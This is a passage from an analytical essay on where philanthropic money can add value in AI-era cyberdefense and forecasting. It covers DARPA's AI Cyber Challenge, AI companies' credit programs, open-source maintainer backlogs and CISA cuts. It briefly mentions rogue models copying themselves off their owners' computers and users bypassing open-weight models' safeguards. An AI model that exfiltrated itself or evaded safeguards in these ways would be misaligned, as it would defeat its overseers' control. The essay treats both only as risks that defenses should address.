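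The argument applies less well to another item on the list, AI systems that make more accurate forecasts. Coefficient Giving thought that leading general-purpose models might reach superforecasters' level without special training, in which case AI companies would supply much of the accuracy anyway. A donor would then add more by paying for good questions and for ways to get the answers to decision-makers.

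### The same dispute over nuclear risk

Effective altruists have had a similar argument about nuclear war. Governments spend billions of dollars a year on diplomacy, intelligence and the safe control of weapons, while donors spend very little. In 2020 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, decided to leave the field. By one estimate, annual philanthropic funding fell from $50 million to $30 million.

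Some argue that total government spending is a poor guide to what a donor can add, because governments and donors cannot fund all the same things. A defense ministry, for example, will not pay an outside group to criticize its plans or lobby for a different policy. Such work may even become more valuable as the government's budget grows, since a successful critic can then redirect more money.

People who raise the neglectedness objection think a donor should count money from every source. They argue that governments would probably have paid for the unfunded projects if they were valuable, and that there may be good reasons, hard for an outsider to see, why nobody has. They also argue that a donor who counts only philanthropic money should count only the part of the problem that philanthropy can solve.

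Governments would plausibly fill valuable gaps in work that they want and can buy, such as better sensors or safer storage. They are much less likely to fill gaps in independent criticism, which loses much of its value if the government pays for it. Likewise, a government may well fund a cyberdefense tool that protects its own networks. It has less reason to fund outsiders who publish security flaws that its intelligence agencies would like to exploit, or forecasters who show that its policy is likely to fail.

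MacArthur's departure also shows how hard it can be for a newcomer to tell from a funding gap alone why a funder left. Some people took the departure as a sign that the money had achieved little. An outside evaluation had found no clear path from the foundation's recent work on weapons-usable material to its long-term goals, but the evaluators warned against applying that finding to the whole field. Others attributed the departure to internal politics and changing priorities.

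### What a small donor can do about a market failure

A market failure leaves a gap that a small donor may be unable to fill. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 worth of security to the firm in the first worked example. The firm wanted $124,000 in total, so it cuts its own spending to $24,000, and the chance of a breach stays the same. The donor could instead offer to pay three-quarters of whatever the firm spends on security. The firm would then spend $347,000, the best amount for society, but the donor would have to pay $260,000 of it. Doing this for 10,000 such firms would cost the donor $2.6 billion, more than seven times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

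A law that made firms pay for the losses they cause could close the same gap without a donor, at least for firms that could afford the damages. Donors can pay for research and advocacy on such a law, but only a government can pass it. Subsidizing prediction markets is expensive, and Works in Progress argues that other ways of gathering information are usually better value.

A small grant achieves more when it pays for something that many people share. Checking the image library costs $200,000 whether ten companies use it or 10,000, and no single company was going to pay for that. A gift to the small hospital also adds more than a gift to the firm. The hospital still gains more than a dollar from each dollar it spends, so in the model it keeps its own spending at $20,000 until the total, including the gift, reaches $124,000.

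Even a free software fix works only if people install it. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw in Microsoft's software that the company had already fixed. According to Crosignani and colleagues, many companies put off updates because they feared the updates would interfere with their other programs. From those companies' machines, NotPetya could steal passwords and use them to reach computers that had the fix.

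## The reply that getting defensive tools sooner is worth paying for

A donor who pays to fix a bank's payment system a year before the bank would have fixed it only speeds up the repair, but that is sometimes worth the money. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) accept that companies will eventually build most valuable AI tools, but argue that having some of them a few months earlier could matter a great deal. They wrote the paper for Forethought, an organization that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI.

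### The argument for speeding tools up

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt divide the most promising tools into three groups:

- **Epistemic tools** help people work out what is true and what is likely to happen. AI forecasting is in this group, along with fact-checking and help with philosophical questions.
- **Coordination tools** help people reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them.
- **Risk-targeted tools** deal with a particular danger. AI for information security is in this group, along with automated safety research and monitoring for pandemic pathogens.

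Good forecasts of new technologies would give people time to prepare, and rivals who trusted the same forecaster might expect the same things. Better security would slow the spread of powerful models, which could make it easier for developers to agree not to race. It would also make it harder for a rogue model to copy itself off its owner's computers.

The authors do not expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades. They think the gain may be only weeks or months for obviously profitable or fashionable tools, but could be many months or even years for tools that companies have little reason to build, that few people have thought of, or that are delayed by something other than AI. They infer that there is some room to speed up tools in almost every area, because money and talent would not still be flowing into AI if people had already taken all the good opportunities. But the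 same inflow makes it more likely that somebody else will soon take any given opportunity.

AI is improving quickly, so a delay of a few months could leave defenders using much weaker systems than attackers. A delay can also change whether an offensive or defensive capability comes first. Suppose attackers start using a new model in June to break into hospitals. Hospitals can fix the flaws beforehand if a repair tool is ready in May, but not if it is ready in September. Some defensive tools also have to come early enough for people to build other defenses on them.

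### When a head start disappears

*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) explains how a donor's head start can disappear. Companies may already be taking the best opportunities. The donor's project may also crowd out other work, which would put the tool back on its old schedule unless the donor keeps paying. And automation may make a project that is expensive this year trivially cheap next year.

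New models can also make the work irrelevant, either because it is incompatible with them or because it is no longer needed. Deep learning, for example, made an earlier generation of translation software obsolete.

Proponents of this reply think speeding up a tool can still be worthwhile if the gain comes at a crucial time, even if it soon disappears. It can also be worthwhile if the gain lasts reasonably long, for example because early progress makes later progress easier. In both cases, the grant has to actually speed up development.

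They point out that markets may take a year or two to catch up, and suggest work where a lead should last longer. This includes tools that companies have little commercial incentive to build, and tasks that are slow to automate because they need human participants or biological experiments. A donor can also attract other investment by demonstrating that a tool is valuable. To keep the work from becoming irrelevant, they recommend aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and preferring general resources such as good datasets to software built for one model.

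Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up such tools now, but some people who accept the basic argument think it justifies much less work. One critic suggested about 5%, partly because politicians and businesses already want better predictions and negotiating tools. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* draws heavily on the Forethought paper but recommends that only a few hundred people work on this for now. It says there is much less commercial pressure for forecasts outside finance.

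Developing a tool sooner can also do harm. 80,000 Hours worries that work on forecasting could make AI better at planning, which might help it disempower people. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect most tools outside core AI research to have very little effect on the overall pace of AI, but they would count it as a drawback if a tool brought dangerous AI closer.

### What six months could be worth

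Suppose a $1 million grant produces a tool that repairs flaws in hospital software six months before a company would have released an equally good one. Hospitals would install either tool immediately. The tool prevents $50,000 of harm in an ordinary month and $2 million a month during three months of heavy attacks, which will come at some point. The grant's benefit includes only the harm prevented in months when hospitals would otherwise have had no such tool.

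| Case | Head start | Months of heavy attacks covered | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Attacks in months 4–6 | 6 months | 3 | $6.15 million |
| (b) Attacks two years later | 6 months | 0 | $300,000 |
| (c) New general model does the same job from month 3; attacks in months 4–6 | 2 months | 0 | $100,000 |
| (c) Same new model; attacks in months 1–3 | 2 months | 2 | $4 million |

In case (b) the company's tool is in place long before the attacks, so the grant does nothing to stop them unless its head start lasts. Suppose stopping the attacks requires an improved version of the tool, which would otherwise arrive a month after they begin. If early bug reports from hospitals get that version finished a month sooner, the grant prevents almost another $2 million of harm.

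A donor will rarely know when the attacks are coming. If they are equally likely to fill any one of the next 12 quarters, each month has a one-in-twelve chance of heavy attacks, and having the tool for that month is worth $212,500 on average. Getting the tool six months sooner is then worth about $1.3 million, a little more than the grant, while getting it two months sooner is worth only $425,000.

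### How faster AI progress changes the value of a lead

Models' hacking ability has grown faster than people expected. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts were close on most tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber tasks, measured in human expert time, that leading models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since significantly outperformed that trend.

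Suppose a grant pays for software that lets a model find and repair flaws in tasks twice as long as before. If defensive skill grows at the same rate, models without the software catch up in eight months on the older estimate and in less than five on the newer one. But defenders who are six months late are also further behind at the newer rate, because the length of task a model can handle grows by a factor of about 2.4 in that time, compared with about 1.7 at the older rate.

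AISI also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models at hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. Defenders with early access to a closed model have roughly this long before anyone can run something similar. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A defensive tool that arrives six months late may miss most or all of that time. Defenders have even less time if attackers find ways to misuse the closed models.

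In the hospital example, suppose everything happens three times as fast. The head start shrinks to two months, but the attacks now come within one year instead of three, and they do the same $6 million of preventable harm in one month. The grant still has a one-in-six chance of covering the attacks, so it is worth about $1.1 million, only slightly less than before. If only the head start shrinks, the grant is worth $425,000. Faster progress therefore weakens the case for such a grant mainly when it shrinks the head start by a larger factor than it speeds up the danger.

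### Which work a better model makes obsolete

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt name four ways to speed up a tool: improving data and evaluations, building software around existing models, directing computing power to the tool, and removing obstacles that have little to do with AI. They leave out new learning algorithms, which are usually too general to favor one application. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), suggests that donors who want such work to last avoid problems that more computing power will solve by default and problems that companies already have strong reasons to solve.

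**Scaffolding**, the software around a model, is the most likely to become obsolete. A forecasting scaffold might tell a model to look up how often similar events happened, search the news, and combine several estimates. Finnveden expects future forecasting systems to move between such steps without a fixed sequence. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also expect new models to make some scaffolding obsolete, but they think it can still be worth building if it helps during a critical period or produces something lasting, such as training data. In *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting*, Ozzie Gooen left open whether scaffolding or better models matter more.

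Data and evaluations can last longer. A better model still needs testing, so a good evaluation stays useful until models score close to the maximum. It also gives developers a target, though training toward that target can improve other abilities, including unwanted ones. A dataset stays useful only if it contains information that newer models lack or that companies won't collect themselves.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that investors are probably already interested in AI forecasting, and that data infrastructure may be the most useful thing to fund in the near term. One example is a model trained only on text from before a certain date. Researchers who want to test a method for making five-year forecasts normally have to wait five years. With a model trained on nothing written after 2015, they could test the method today on events in 2020. A newer general model can't replace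 it, because its training data includes what happened.

Such models are hard to build because web pages often contain later edits that give away the answer. Developers could train a model on text in date order, but they would have to commit to this before an expensive training run starts. Finnveden also wanted AI systems to write forecasting questions and then check the outcomes, which would provide large amounts of data for training and testing. Better models make this easier, but researchers would still need the questions.

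General models may also improve some kinds of forecasting much faster than others. A commenter on *AI for epistemics*, another Forethought article, argued that AI is speeding up fields with quick feedback, such as math and coding, more than long-horizon strategy. A forecast about next week can be checked far sooner than one about ten years from now. If the commenter is right, a donor would add more by funding work on long-range forecasts, because waiting for a better model is less likely to improve them.

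As models improve and do more of the research, whoever assigns computing power will have more say over which tools come first. Few donors could buy enough computing power to compete with AI companies, so most would have to persuade companies or governments to use theirs for defensive tools. This overlaps with existing efforts to get powerful people to care about safety, but a government may care about safety and still have no plan for which tools to build when better models arrive.

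**Obstacles outside AI** can delay the use of defensive tools, some for longer than others. A better model could quickly write a clearer interface for a hospital's security staff, but it couldn't approve the purchase or train the staff. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) attributes slow AI adoption in the US federal government to a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems and legal requirements. Officials also risk blame if something new fails and gain little if it works. If AI progress is accelerating, the gap in ability grows even when a government stays just one year behind.

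Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal adoption had sped up but a few large agencies still accounted for most of the use.

Slow adoption can cancel the benefit of getting a tool early. If hospitals need nine months to install the repair tool, the attacks in case (a) end three months before anyone uses it. Cutting the installation time to three months would let the early tool prevent the full $6 million of harm from those attacks. A better model would not replace the work of speeding up installation unless it also shortened the hospitals' approval and training.

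A donor could have an emergency tool built outside government, but officials would still have to approve it and learn to use it during the crisis, which might take as long as developing their own. Preparation helps more if the agency tries the tool and approves it beforehand. As Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) points out, that usually requires someone inside the agency who will stake their reputation on it. A grant for adoption therefore also has to give that person a reason to take the risk.

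## Cyberdefense: what governments and companies pay for and what they leave

The neglectedness objection implies that governments and companies have already paid for the most useful defensive work, while the public-goods reply implies that gaps remain in shared software and among defenders too poor to buy protection. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) is a good first test of these claims. This government contest produced free tools that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help, and it ended long enough ago that we can see who has adopted the tools.

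### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US agency for ambitious health research. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in 2024, and seven reached the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the event from the finalists' code, the organizers' records and discussions with the teams. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

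For the final, the organizers took 24 real open-source projects, including image libraries and medical software, and planted 63 flaws in copies of them. They based most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them from scratch, so that a language model could not recall the answers from its training data. Some tasks covered whole projects, the largest of which had 4.9 million lines of code. Others covered only a recent change, as when a maintainer reviews a contributor's work.

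A typical system began with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one crashes it. A language model read the code and wrote scripts to generate inputs that random changes would almost never produce, such as a valid PDF containing a form. When an input caused a crash, a model looked for the cause and wrote a fix. The system then rebuilt the program, retried the crashing input and usually ran the project's own tests.

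A team earned six points for a correct repair and two for an input that proved a flaw existed if it submitted them at once. Both values fell by half as the deadline approached. Teams could also earn up to one point for judging whether a bug report was genuine, and up to seven for correctly linking the proof, repair and report for the same flaw. They lost points for wrong links and for a high rate of wrong submissions. A team that was right only 40% of the time on a task lost 13% of its score for that task. These accuracy penalties moved Theori, a US and South Korean firm, from second place to third, which reduced its prize by $1.5 million.

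In the final round, each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per finalist, for developing the systems. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Prizes for the whole contest totaled more than $29 million, according to DARPA (2025).

The finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). Some accounts give 77% and 61% because DARPA first reported that the organizers had planted 70 flaws. An editor's note to its announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), gives the corrected percentages. The announcement also mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but they repaired 80% of those. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of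 the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with repairs for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which teams had repaired 12.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared this with the bounties companies pay for bug reports, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison makes the tools look somewhat cheaper than they are, because the $152 leaves out the prizes, the two years of development and the time of the people who have to check the results. But DARPA has already paid for the development, and anyone can now use the finalists' code without paying for it again.

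#### What held the systems back

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, mostly because its system kept running. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Its system and Theori's both stopped partway through the final. Another finalist lost most of its repair points because of a bug in the code that submitted repairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the flaws were by trying simple methods on each one separately, under ideal conditions. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general coding tool, repaired 33 when given the input that caused each crash. The researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied basic methods like these would have finished in the top three. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of that improvement.

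Repairs were harder to trust. Two reviewers read the 53 repairs by Claude Code that had passed every automatic check and found 20 of them wrong. A simpler repair tool did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57. Some repairs stopped the crash without removing the flaw, and one made an image library draw the wrong colors at the edges. The two tools together used about $341 of model time, while checking their repairs by hand took two person-weeks. Both ran on a model from February 2025 that is far behind current ones, so the error rate today is probably lower. The extra work of checking repairs, compared with generating them, has mattered more since then, as AI tools have begun to find flaws faster than people can deal with them.

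### From the contest to real software

DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that each team could earn up to $200,000 in total and $10,000 per project, and that DARPA tracked how the teams worked with each project's maintainers. When this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

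So $570,000 of the prize money went unclaimed. The teams may have lacked something other than money, such as engineers' time or maintainers willing to work with them. The limit of $10,000 per project may also have been too low to make the harder jobs worthwhile. Either way, a donor who only added to the prize fund in 2025 would have changed nothing.

The teams had much less success with the organizations that run power grids, hospitals and water systems. DARPA introduced them to operators and briefed industry councils, but Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations, according to Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and some thought their own security staff were enough. Others wanted the help but could not get permission, which Nighswander called the biggest limitation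 so far.

This looks mainly like a problem of adoption, though some research problems remain. Much of the software in medical devices and industrial machines is available only as binary code, the numbers a processor runs. Binary code is harder for AI systems to analyze than the source code programmers write, and Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for its work on medical devices. That project is the contest's biggest success with infrastructure so far, and it had the US Department of Health and Human Services as a partner and the cooperation of device makers and hospitals.

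The finalists' systems also suit a contest better than a small volunteer project. They ran on large groups of cloud machines and cost hundreds of dollars per task, as Zhang and colleagues point out, while a small project needs a tool that runs cheaply on one computer. Adapting the systems is ordinary engineering that wins few prizes and produces few papers, and no single user has much reason to pay for it, so it is a plausible thing for a donor to fund.

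Another contest to find flaws would be a much weaker use of the money. The contest's systems led in raw ability only briefly. In April 2026, eight months after the final, Anthropic announced that its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The finalists now compete on price. Trail of Bits' research director told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a leading model without realizing it and get little useful information. Trail of Bits has an interest in saying so, but its system does avoid the most expensive models by splitting the work into small steps.

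### What AI companies have committed

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public at first. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Two of the flaws the model found support the public-goods reply, because they had gone unfixed despite hundreds of billions of dollars of security spending. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. The other had been in FFmpeg, a free video library used in many other programs, for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

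But Anthropic fixed this neglect without help from safety donors. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, plus $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two Linux Foundation programs for open-source security, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used free programs. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, which Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes as entirely credits.

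Two announcements may include some of the same cash. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from AI and cloud companies three weeks before Glasswing. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* lists five contributors, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. AWS gave $2.5 million, and five contributions of that size would total $12.5 million, so Anthropic's $2.5 million is probably its share of the same money.

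OpenAI has made the largest commitment, promising $1 billion in September 2026 to help defenders of essential services use Daybreak, its set of models and tools for cyberdefense. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water systems, power companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. These are close to the groups that will go without cyberdefense if the public-goods reply is right.

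Most of the $1 billion is probably product credit. The announcement describes it in one place as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships, without giving an amount for each, and in another as "subsidized Daybreak access". OpenAI's product page, *Daybreak*, describes it as "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". OpenAI has also given $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security, again without a breakdown.

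| Commitment in 2026 | Credits | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Most of $1 billion, probably | No separate figure |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | $4 million |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | None |
| OpenAI, open-source support | Part of $17 million | No separate figure |
| AI and cloud companies, through the Linux Foundation | None | $12.5 million |

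The identifiable cash totals $16.5 million, or $14 million if that figure includes Anthropic's $2.5 million twice. Either amount is about 1.5% of the value of the credits.

#### What a credit is worth

A credit costs the company less than its face value, because the price of using a model is normally higher than the cost of running it. Its value to the recipient depends on whether anyone there can act on the results. Suppose a water utility gets $100,000 in credits and scans the software that runs its pumps. The scan finds 300 possible flaws, and each takes half a day to check and fix. If the utility's only security engineer spends one day a week on this, the job will take almost three years, and another $100,000 in credits would only add more flaws to the list.

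AIxCC gives some evidence that model credits can be plentiful while other things are scarce. Five of the seven finalists used less than a quarter of their credits in the final. But some of them left credits unused because their systems had crashed, and the winner used more than any other team.

OpenAI seems aware of the problem. Its pilot with MS-ISAC, through which state and local governments share information about cyberattacks, combines Daybreak with training and hands-on help. In a separate program with Trail of Bits, experts confirm each flaw and test the repair before it goes to a project's maintainers. That program is helping 41 projects. Both programs supply skilled people as well as software, so they compete more directly with what a donor might fund. It is unclear how large they will become.

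The credits are also short-lived, as OpenAI aims for defenders to use the $1 billion within six months. *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applicants are not guaranteed any credits. OpenAI offers government bodies half off the commercial price for basic access. By the spring of 2027, defenders may be unable to pay for a tool they like. OpenAI might extend the credits then, especially if prices have fallen, but a donor who promised today to pay the bill would remove one of its reasons to do so.

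Together, the commitments make it hard to justify a grant that buys model access for cyberdefense. A $1 million grant would equal a thousandth of OpenAI's offer alone. Such grants are easier to justify for organizations that the companies turn down, and for researchers who need to test models that the companies don't want tested.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Better tools for finding flaws have made free software harder to maintain. According to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and inquiries a month. By August 2026 it was receiving about 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that the project's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same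 AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Many early AI reports were worthless, but more have been right since the spring of 2026, so maintainers can no longer ignore them.

Varun Badhwar, who runs the security firm Endor Labs, said in June that programmers had fixed fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws of recent months. Endor Labs sells help with this problem, and some of the flaws were too new to have been fixed. Still, a donor who pays for more scanning and sends the results to volunteers may add to the backlog without making anyone safer. The reports could also do harm if they leak before the repairs are ready.

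Industry has responded quickly. Poireault counted at least five large efforts that began within about two months in 2026:

- IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat started Lightwell, with $5 billion behind it, to secure the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use.
- Chainguard, a firm that sells secure versions of open-source software, started Athena.
- The Linux Foundation started Akrites, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several banks.
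- An organization for open-source software in finance started OSERA.
- NVIDIA started the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents as building on Akrites.

Akrites comes closest to paying for the public good itself. The Linux Foundation (2026) plans a shared team that will confirm flaws, prepare repairs and work with maintainers before the flaws become public. Akrites will also take over important packages that have no active maintainer. Alpha-Omega is providing the initial funding, and members contribute engineers and money.

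The members are large users sharing the cost, and they will presumably start with code they use themselves. That code includes most of the popular packages, and securing it provides much of the benefit to everyone else, but the members may leave out software that matters mainly to small water utilities or hospitals in poor countries. The efforts could also interfere with each other. When it announced OSERA, the Linux Foundation warned that separate efforts risked fragmentation and new kinds of dependence on particular suppliers.

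The volunteers have not yet benefited. In November 2026, Politico Europe spoke to more than a dozen people who defend or maintain internet software. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes one of them, the head of the foundation that supports much of the JavaScript ecosystem, as saying, "We're running on fumes." A board member of the PHP Foundation, whose language runs most websites, doubted that the recent attacks would bring in more money.

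Paying maintainers is the clearest opportunity so far for a donor. If an experienced engineer costs $250,000 a year, the companies' $12.5 million would pay 50 engineers for one year to deal with the flaws that might be found using more than $1 billion in credits. A donor could pay for several more, but Akrites or Lightwell might have hired the same engineers, and only a limited number of people know a given project well enough to repair it. The best candidates for a grant are probably maintainers who would work more hours if paid and who look after important packages that no coalition member has adopted.

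### Charitable money for cyberdefense

Charitable funds are tiny compared with company commitments. The Common Good Cyber Fund supports nonprofits that provide security as a public service. In December 2026 it awarded 14 of them two-year grants totaling $3.85 million (Afonso 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees*). The average grant is $275,000, or less than $140,000 a year, which might pay for one engineer.

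The governments of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom finance the fund, along with the Internet Society and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of Craigslist's founder. So at least one established private donor was still active in the field at the end of 2026. The fund is part of a wider program on which the Internet Society plans to spend more than $40 million between 2026 and 2029.

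A donor who gave the fund $1 million a year would increase its annual grants by about half. But the fund's goals only partly match those of a safety donor. Seven of the 14 grants protect people such as journalists and human rights workers from surveillance and online attacks. Five support shared security infrastructure, and two improve coordination and standards.

The infrastructure grants are more relevant. The Shadowserver Foundation, which received money in the fund's first round in 2025, works with police around the world. *The Organizations on the Front Lines of a Safer Internet* (Internet Society, 2026) reports that the foundation recently helped shut down two large online crime operations. This protection is a public good, but a safety donor would still have to show that it reduces severe harms from AI, and shutting down an online fraud may do little to reduce them.

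Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, leads the second fund, Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation, which the founding partners of the investment firm a16z have given $25 million. *Introducing Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation* (Neuberger, 2026) describes a plan to send experts to small cities, schools and rural hospitals to install defenses, train staff and help after attacks. The foundation will begin with two cities and aims for five to ten over five years, so it will reach few of the places that need help. It could still be valuable as a trial, because it addresses a shortage of people and time that credits do not address.

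Providing engineers for every rural hospital in the United States might cost roughly $18 million a year. Neuberger puts the number of these hospitals at 1,800, so if one engineer costs $200,000 a year and can look after 20 hospitals, covering them all would take 90 engineers. The foundation's $25 million, spread over five years and spent on nothing else, would pay for a little over a quarter of the annual cost. OpenAI's $1 billion, if it were cash, would pay for all of it for 55 years. The real cost could easily be several times higher, since hospitals run old and varied equipment, but a group of large donors could afford it. They may still have reasons not to fund it, because the hospitals would need the engineers every year and governments have traditionally paid for some of this work.

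### Whether government money can be relied on

In the United States, the main government source of such help is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other federal agencies and the operators of essential services. It has lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, since January 2025, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). The Trump administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress settled on a cut of about $300 million.

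The administration wants further cuts in 2027. Its request for CISA is about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than the agency received in 2025 (McKay 2026, *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix 2026) puts the proposed cut at $700 million, evidently from a different baseline, and reports that it could mean 900 more layoffs. Congress has not yet decided. Meanwhile, CISA plans to hire more than 300 people. In October it also began a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

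The cuts already affect the poorest defenders. In late August 2026, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to infrastructure operators. It called the services redundant, but it was also short of staff. James Lewis, a researcher who helped shape earlier US cyber policy, told McKay about water utilities with a dozen employees, where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time". Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that such organizations have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defenses.

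This does not show up in total government spending. The Defense Department's cyber request grew by $5.4 billion from 2026 to 2027, and the proposed cut to CISA is only about 7% of that increase. A donor who looked at the combined budget would conclude that cyberdefense was becoming less neglected, even though a small water utility lost its free assessment that same year. The government's newest effort, Gold Eagle, does not obviously help either. The White House started it in July 2026 to collect reports of flaws and get them fixed. CISA is expected to take part, but the White House said that it would use "existing authorities and resources".

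#### The CVE list

The CVE program shows the risk of reacting too quickly to a funding scare. It gives every publicly known software flaw a number, so that people in different organizations can be sure they are discussing the same one. The US government pays for the program, and the nonprofit MITRE runs it under contract. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA extended the contract in April 2025, just after several members of the program's board had announced a new CVE Foundation to take over the program.

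The extension ran out in March 2026 without another crisis, though many people had expected one. In January, officials told the board that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and CISA now calls the program fully funded, according to CSO.

A donor who gave several million dollars in April 2025 would probably have paid for something CISA was about to fund anyway. The government had a strong reason to keep funding the list, because its own agencies use it every day. A smaller grant might have been worth more as insurance. For perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, a donor could pay lawyers and engineers to prepare an organization to run the list if the government withdrew. The plan might never be used, but a month without new numbers could slow down defenders everywhere.

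CISA, by contrast, has stopped its free assessments, and the operators who used them cannot easily pay for replacements and have little political influence. In the short run, a donor who paid for assessments in one state would therefore probably fund some that would not otherwise happen. But Congress might take the donor's work as a sign that the federal service was unnecessary.

### Which gaps a donor could fill

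The objection holds for building AI that finds flaws, where DARPA and the AI companies have spent far more than donors could, but the reply is correct that repair work, small operators and shared services get much less funding. Many of these gaps, however, matter more for ordinary crime and accidents than for severe harms from AI. The companies' commitments concentrate on essential services and open-source code, while the shortlist in Chaver's survey concerns access to powerful AI systems and what those systems can do without permission. Protecting a rural hospital, for example, does not prevent model theft, and it helps a safety donor's cause mainly if AI makes it possible to attack many hospitals at once.

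The table gives a judgment on each task, assuming a donor with between $1 million and $20 million a year.

| Task | Who pays now | What they leave | Could a donor fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI that finds flaws in source code | DARPA, AI companies, security firms | Very little | No |
| Giving defenders access to strong models | OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in credits | Applicants they reject, and bills after the credits end | Rarely, and better to wait until the credits end |
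| Analyzing the binary code in medical and industrial devices | US health department, some security firms | Many device types, and research on better methods | Partly, if device makers cooperate |
| Checking that automatic repairs are correct | Contest finalists, universities, AI companies | Independent tests and cheap tools for small projects | Yes, for a few million dollars |
| Confirming and repairing flaws in shared code | Volunteers, Alpha-Omega, Akrites members, Red Hat | A large backlog, especially in packages that big companies ignore | Yes, by paying maintainers whom no coalition supports |
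| Installing defenses at small utilities and hospitals | Operators, CISA, the a16z partners' foundation, OpenAI's pilot | Most small operators, after CISA's cuts | In some regions, but not nationally |
| Running the CVE list | CISA | A tested backup in case funding stops | Only the backup |
| Nonprofit services such as Shadowserver | Five governments, the Internet Society, Craig Newmark | Steady salaries for small teams | Yes, where the service reduces AI risk |
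| Protecting AI models from theft and computer systems from rogue AI | AI companies, a few safety donors | Work that too few experienced people do | Yes, if it can recruit them and AI companies adopt the results |

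## Forecasting: what IARPA, markets and philanthropy paid for

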